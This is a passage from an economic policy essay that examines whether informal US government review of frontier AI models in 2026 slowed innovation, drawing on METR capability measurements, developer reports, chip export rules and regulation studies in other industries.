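where d is the developer's own delay, r is the competitor's delay and W is the planned length of the window. If the competitor waits only five days, the loss is 8/112, or about 7%. A competitor that escapes review altogether, such as a Chinese developer, has an r of zero, so equal treatment of American companies gives no protection against it. Even an equal delay has a price, because the developer has to pay its staff and lenders for 13 more days before the money comes in.

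A developer that loses 12% of its sales window can lose more or less than 12% of its income, depending on when sales are highest. If daily sales start at zero and climb steadily until the window closes, a late launch cuts off the busiest days, and the developer loses about 22% of its income. If customers instead rush to buy at launch and daily sales then fall steadily to zero over 112 days, the developer loses only the quiet days at the end, worth about 1% of its income.

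Losing 12% of revenue could still wipe out a model's profit. A model that cost $2 billion and earned $20 million a day would make a profit of $240 million over 112 days but lose $20 million over 99 days. A developer that expected this to happen to every future model would have good reason to spend less on training.

Ball gives no figures for his claim, and developers don't publish what each model costs and earns, so nobody outside the companies can replace these invented numbers with real ones. Subscribers also generally keep paying during a two-week wait, so the developer loses revenue only from those who leave and from new customers who would have joined. Ball is probably right that delay costs money, but two weeks may cost much less than in the simple calculation.

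### What investors have done since June

Ball also feared a market panic. If investors expected officials to keep the best models from most customers, they might conclude that companies had built too many data centers. The panic could then spread to nuclear power, natural gas and battery companies, whose plans depend on demand from AI.

Uncertainty about what officials will allow can delay investment even when investors do not panic. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why a company may postpone a project that looks profitable if it cannot recover the money later and expects to know more soon. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. There is a 60% chance that its owner can sell frontier models worldwide and earn $16 billion, and a 40% chance that officials limit sales to approved customers and the data center earns only $5 billion. Building now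 has an expected profit of $1.6 billion. If the rules will become clear within a year, the owner could wait and build only if worldwide sales are allowed, for an expected profit of $3.6 billion minus the cost of starting late. A clear rule would remove this reason to wait, although the owner would cancel the project if the rule were strict enough.

An AI company that starts late may lose the market to a competitor, which probably helps explain why companies kept building. The kind of panic Ball described had not followed by early December, and Ball had noted that investors tend to play down this administration's sudden policy changes.

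At a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, gave another reason for the spending. The Next Web reports that he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis". He also admitted that AI revenues do not sustain the capital spending and warned of a possible "air pocket".

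Investors betting on self-improving AI care mainly about what developers can do in their own laboratories, which a 13-day wait hardly affects. But a company that spends more than it earns depends on investors' confidence, so longer waits or the loss of many foreign customers could do much more damage than the delays of 2026 have. Companies have kept spending, but it is unclear how much more they would have spent with clearer rules.

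### How fast models have improved

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour on the older tasks in March 2025.

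Development clearly did not stall after June, but the delays officials caused were too short to detect from time horizons. If review made every public model 13 days late, the best model on sale at any moment would have a time horizon about 8% shorter than otherwise, and the doubling time would not change. A slowdown in development itself would be almost as hard to detect so soon. If the doubling time had risen from 3.6 months to 4 after the export order of June 12, the best time horizon on November 20 would have been only about 10% shorter.

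Errors in the measurement are much larger than that. METR has to estimate how long each task takes people, sometimes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which suggests the general trend is reliable. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

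Equal multiples of time can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparing the pace of 2026 with that of several years earlier is therefore risky. Comparisons within 2026 are safer because the best models had already passed 30 minutes, and beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with each multiple.

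METR's tasks may also miss the part of AI development that review is most likely to slow. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, so developers can train models on them without waiting for customer feedback. If release delays reduce what developers learn from users, the effect should appear first in work where good answers are harder to recognize, such as medical advice, and software benchmarks would show little of it.

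### Evidence from inside the developers

Anthropic is the most interesting company to examine because officials treated it most harshly. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

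METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

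These findings make it hard to argue that the June order seriously damaged Anthropic's research, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. METR's estimate is an average over the whole period since October 2025, so a large speedup in the winter could hide a slight slowdown in the summer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater organizational investment.

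The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI assistance had become more useful since October, or if it was making up for other parts of research that had become harder. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, and because an executive explaining fast releases has a reason to make the cause sound impressive.

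*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete in that work with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. One extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 1, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Someone might be tempted to blame the government for this shortfall.

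Limits on public access are an unlikely cause. Although those months coincide almost exactly with the start of informal licensing, OpenAI's researchers could use unreleased models throughout. Naam's explanation is better: real research is much messier than a benchmark whose tasks have clear answers, and the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's figures was already large.

### A comparison that could detect an effect

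Review could have slowed progress even if progress was fast after June, because AI assistance and new chips might have made it faster still without review. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without review, usually by finding a similar group that did not face it.

Such a comparison could work like this, again with invented numbers. Developers that face review improve their models by 6 points a month on some index before June and by 7 afterward. Exempt developers go from 4 points a month to 7. Both groups sped up, the exempt group by 3 points a month and the reviewed group by only 1. If the two groups would otherwise have sped up equally, review reduced the reviewed developers' improvement by 2 points a month.

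American open-weight developers are the obvious exempt group to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may be too different. They have less computing power, and they can learn from the leaders' models once those are public. A delay to a leading model might therefore slow the exempt developers too, which would make the effect of review look smaller than it was.

Better evidence could come from differences in waiting time that are unrelated to the models themselves. Officials might take a month when several models arrive together, and a week when reviewers have little else to do. A researcher could then check whether developers that happened to wait longer spent less on research over the next six months or made smaller improvements. It would be just as important to count the new products that outside companies built on each model. Such a study would need the start and end dates of each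 review, which the government keeps secret.

### Limits on computing power

American policy toward China, by contrast, restricts what companies need to develop models. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been able to use Nvidia's chips in data centers outside China without importing them.

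Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Over two years, that would mean two major releases instead of four. If Moonshot instead had to wait 13 days for consent before each release, it could still make all four, each 13 days late, because it could use its chips to train the next model while it waited.

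Moonshot's figure is a prediction about a complete cutoff, and the rule was only a week old when the report appeared. Chinese companies also face other pressures. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly to efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

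The chip rule is formal licensing with a published text, yet it would probably slow Moonshot far more than informal review has slowed any American developer. The pace of development depends more on what the government restricts than on whether it does so formally. An informal request to limit research could have a similar effect. For example, a company that complied with the NSA's reported request to pause work on cryptography would have stopped making discoveries in that field as well as publishing them.

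### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured how regulation affects innovation in industries with longer records than AI. Medical devices are a close match for AI review because the FDA must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared the first device of each new type with the ones that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process. By Stern's rough calculation, a delay that long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they can least afford the wait.

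Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. They fell meaningfully after the agency published objective guidelines for evaluating a type of device. Companies needed approval both before and after the guidelines appeared, so this result comes close to separating the effect of uncertainty from the burden of the rule itself. The separation is imperfect because the agency may publish guidelines only once it has learned how to judge a device, and that experience would speed up reviews anyway.

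The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed both the burden and the uncertainty when it took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

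Many of the missing apps would have failed, but nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some of the successes. The same reasoning applies to products built on AI models. It suggests that denying most companies access to a model for a long time would do more harm than delaying everyone for two weeks.

The study is less useful for estimating the effects of informal review. It relies heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, so other changes in the app business could account for some of the decline. It also cannot separate the effects of the law's new duties, such as having a legal basis for using personal data, from the effects of app makers' uncertainty about what the law required.

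French labor law comes closer to showing the effect of a clear burden. Many of its rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, and employers know this in advance. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses company records and patents to study companies near that threshold. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below it. Companies just below the threshold also respond less to growing demand for their products, presumably because innovation would lead them to hire more people and become subject to the extra rules. The paper's economic model implies that the regulation reduces innovation across the French economy by 5% to 6%.

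Nearly all of that loss was in small improvements, while radical innovation was largely unaffected. A company that expects a breakthrough has enough to gain that it will accept the extra rules. This differs from Lyons's prediction that approval would push AI developers toward standardized products. But French labor law doesn't regulate what a company makes, and a review of the product itself could discourage unusual designs.

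Of the three studies, Stern's has the clearest lesson for informal licensing. American officials have so far imposed fairly short waits but kept the standard secret, so the uncertainty may harm innovation more than the waits do. If AI resembles medical devices in this respect, the government could reduce that harm by publishing more of the procedure, even if it kept reviewing the same models.

### When review helps innovation

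Clearer rules may already have helped in AI. Delays to models in Europe became rarer, and the researchers who counted those delays suggested clearer rules as one reason.

Testing can also help a new product succeed by giving buyers reasons to trust it. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied this in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), using coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. The EU required less testing of stents before sale than the United States did, so Europeans got more stents and got them sooner, but their doctors knew less about how well each new one worked.

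Grennan and Town modeled the tradeoff between early access to medical devices and better information about them. They found that American testing requirements were close to the best balance and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The result depends on how quickly doctors learn from using a device. AI customers may learn much faster, since they can try a new model on thousands of tasks in a day, but rare dangers would be much harder to discover that way, so trustworthy tests could still be valuable to them.

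But the benefit comes from information that buyers can see. A doctor choosing an American stent could read its trial results, while a hospital choosing an AI model in 2026 cannot read what the government's reviewers found and may not even know whether they examined the model. The developer has to accept the delay but cannot show customers a result.
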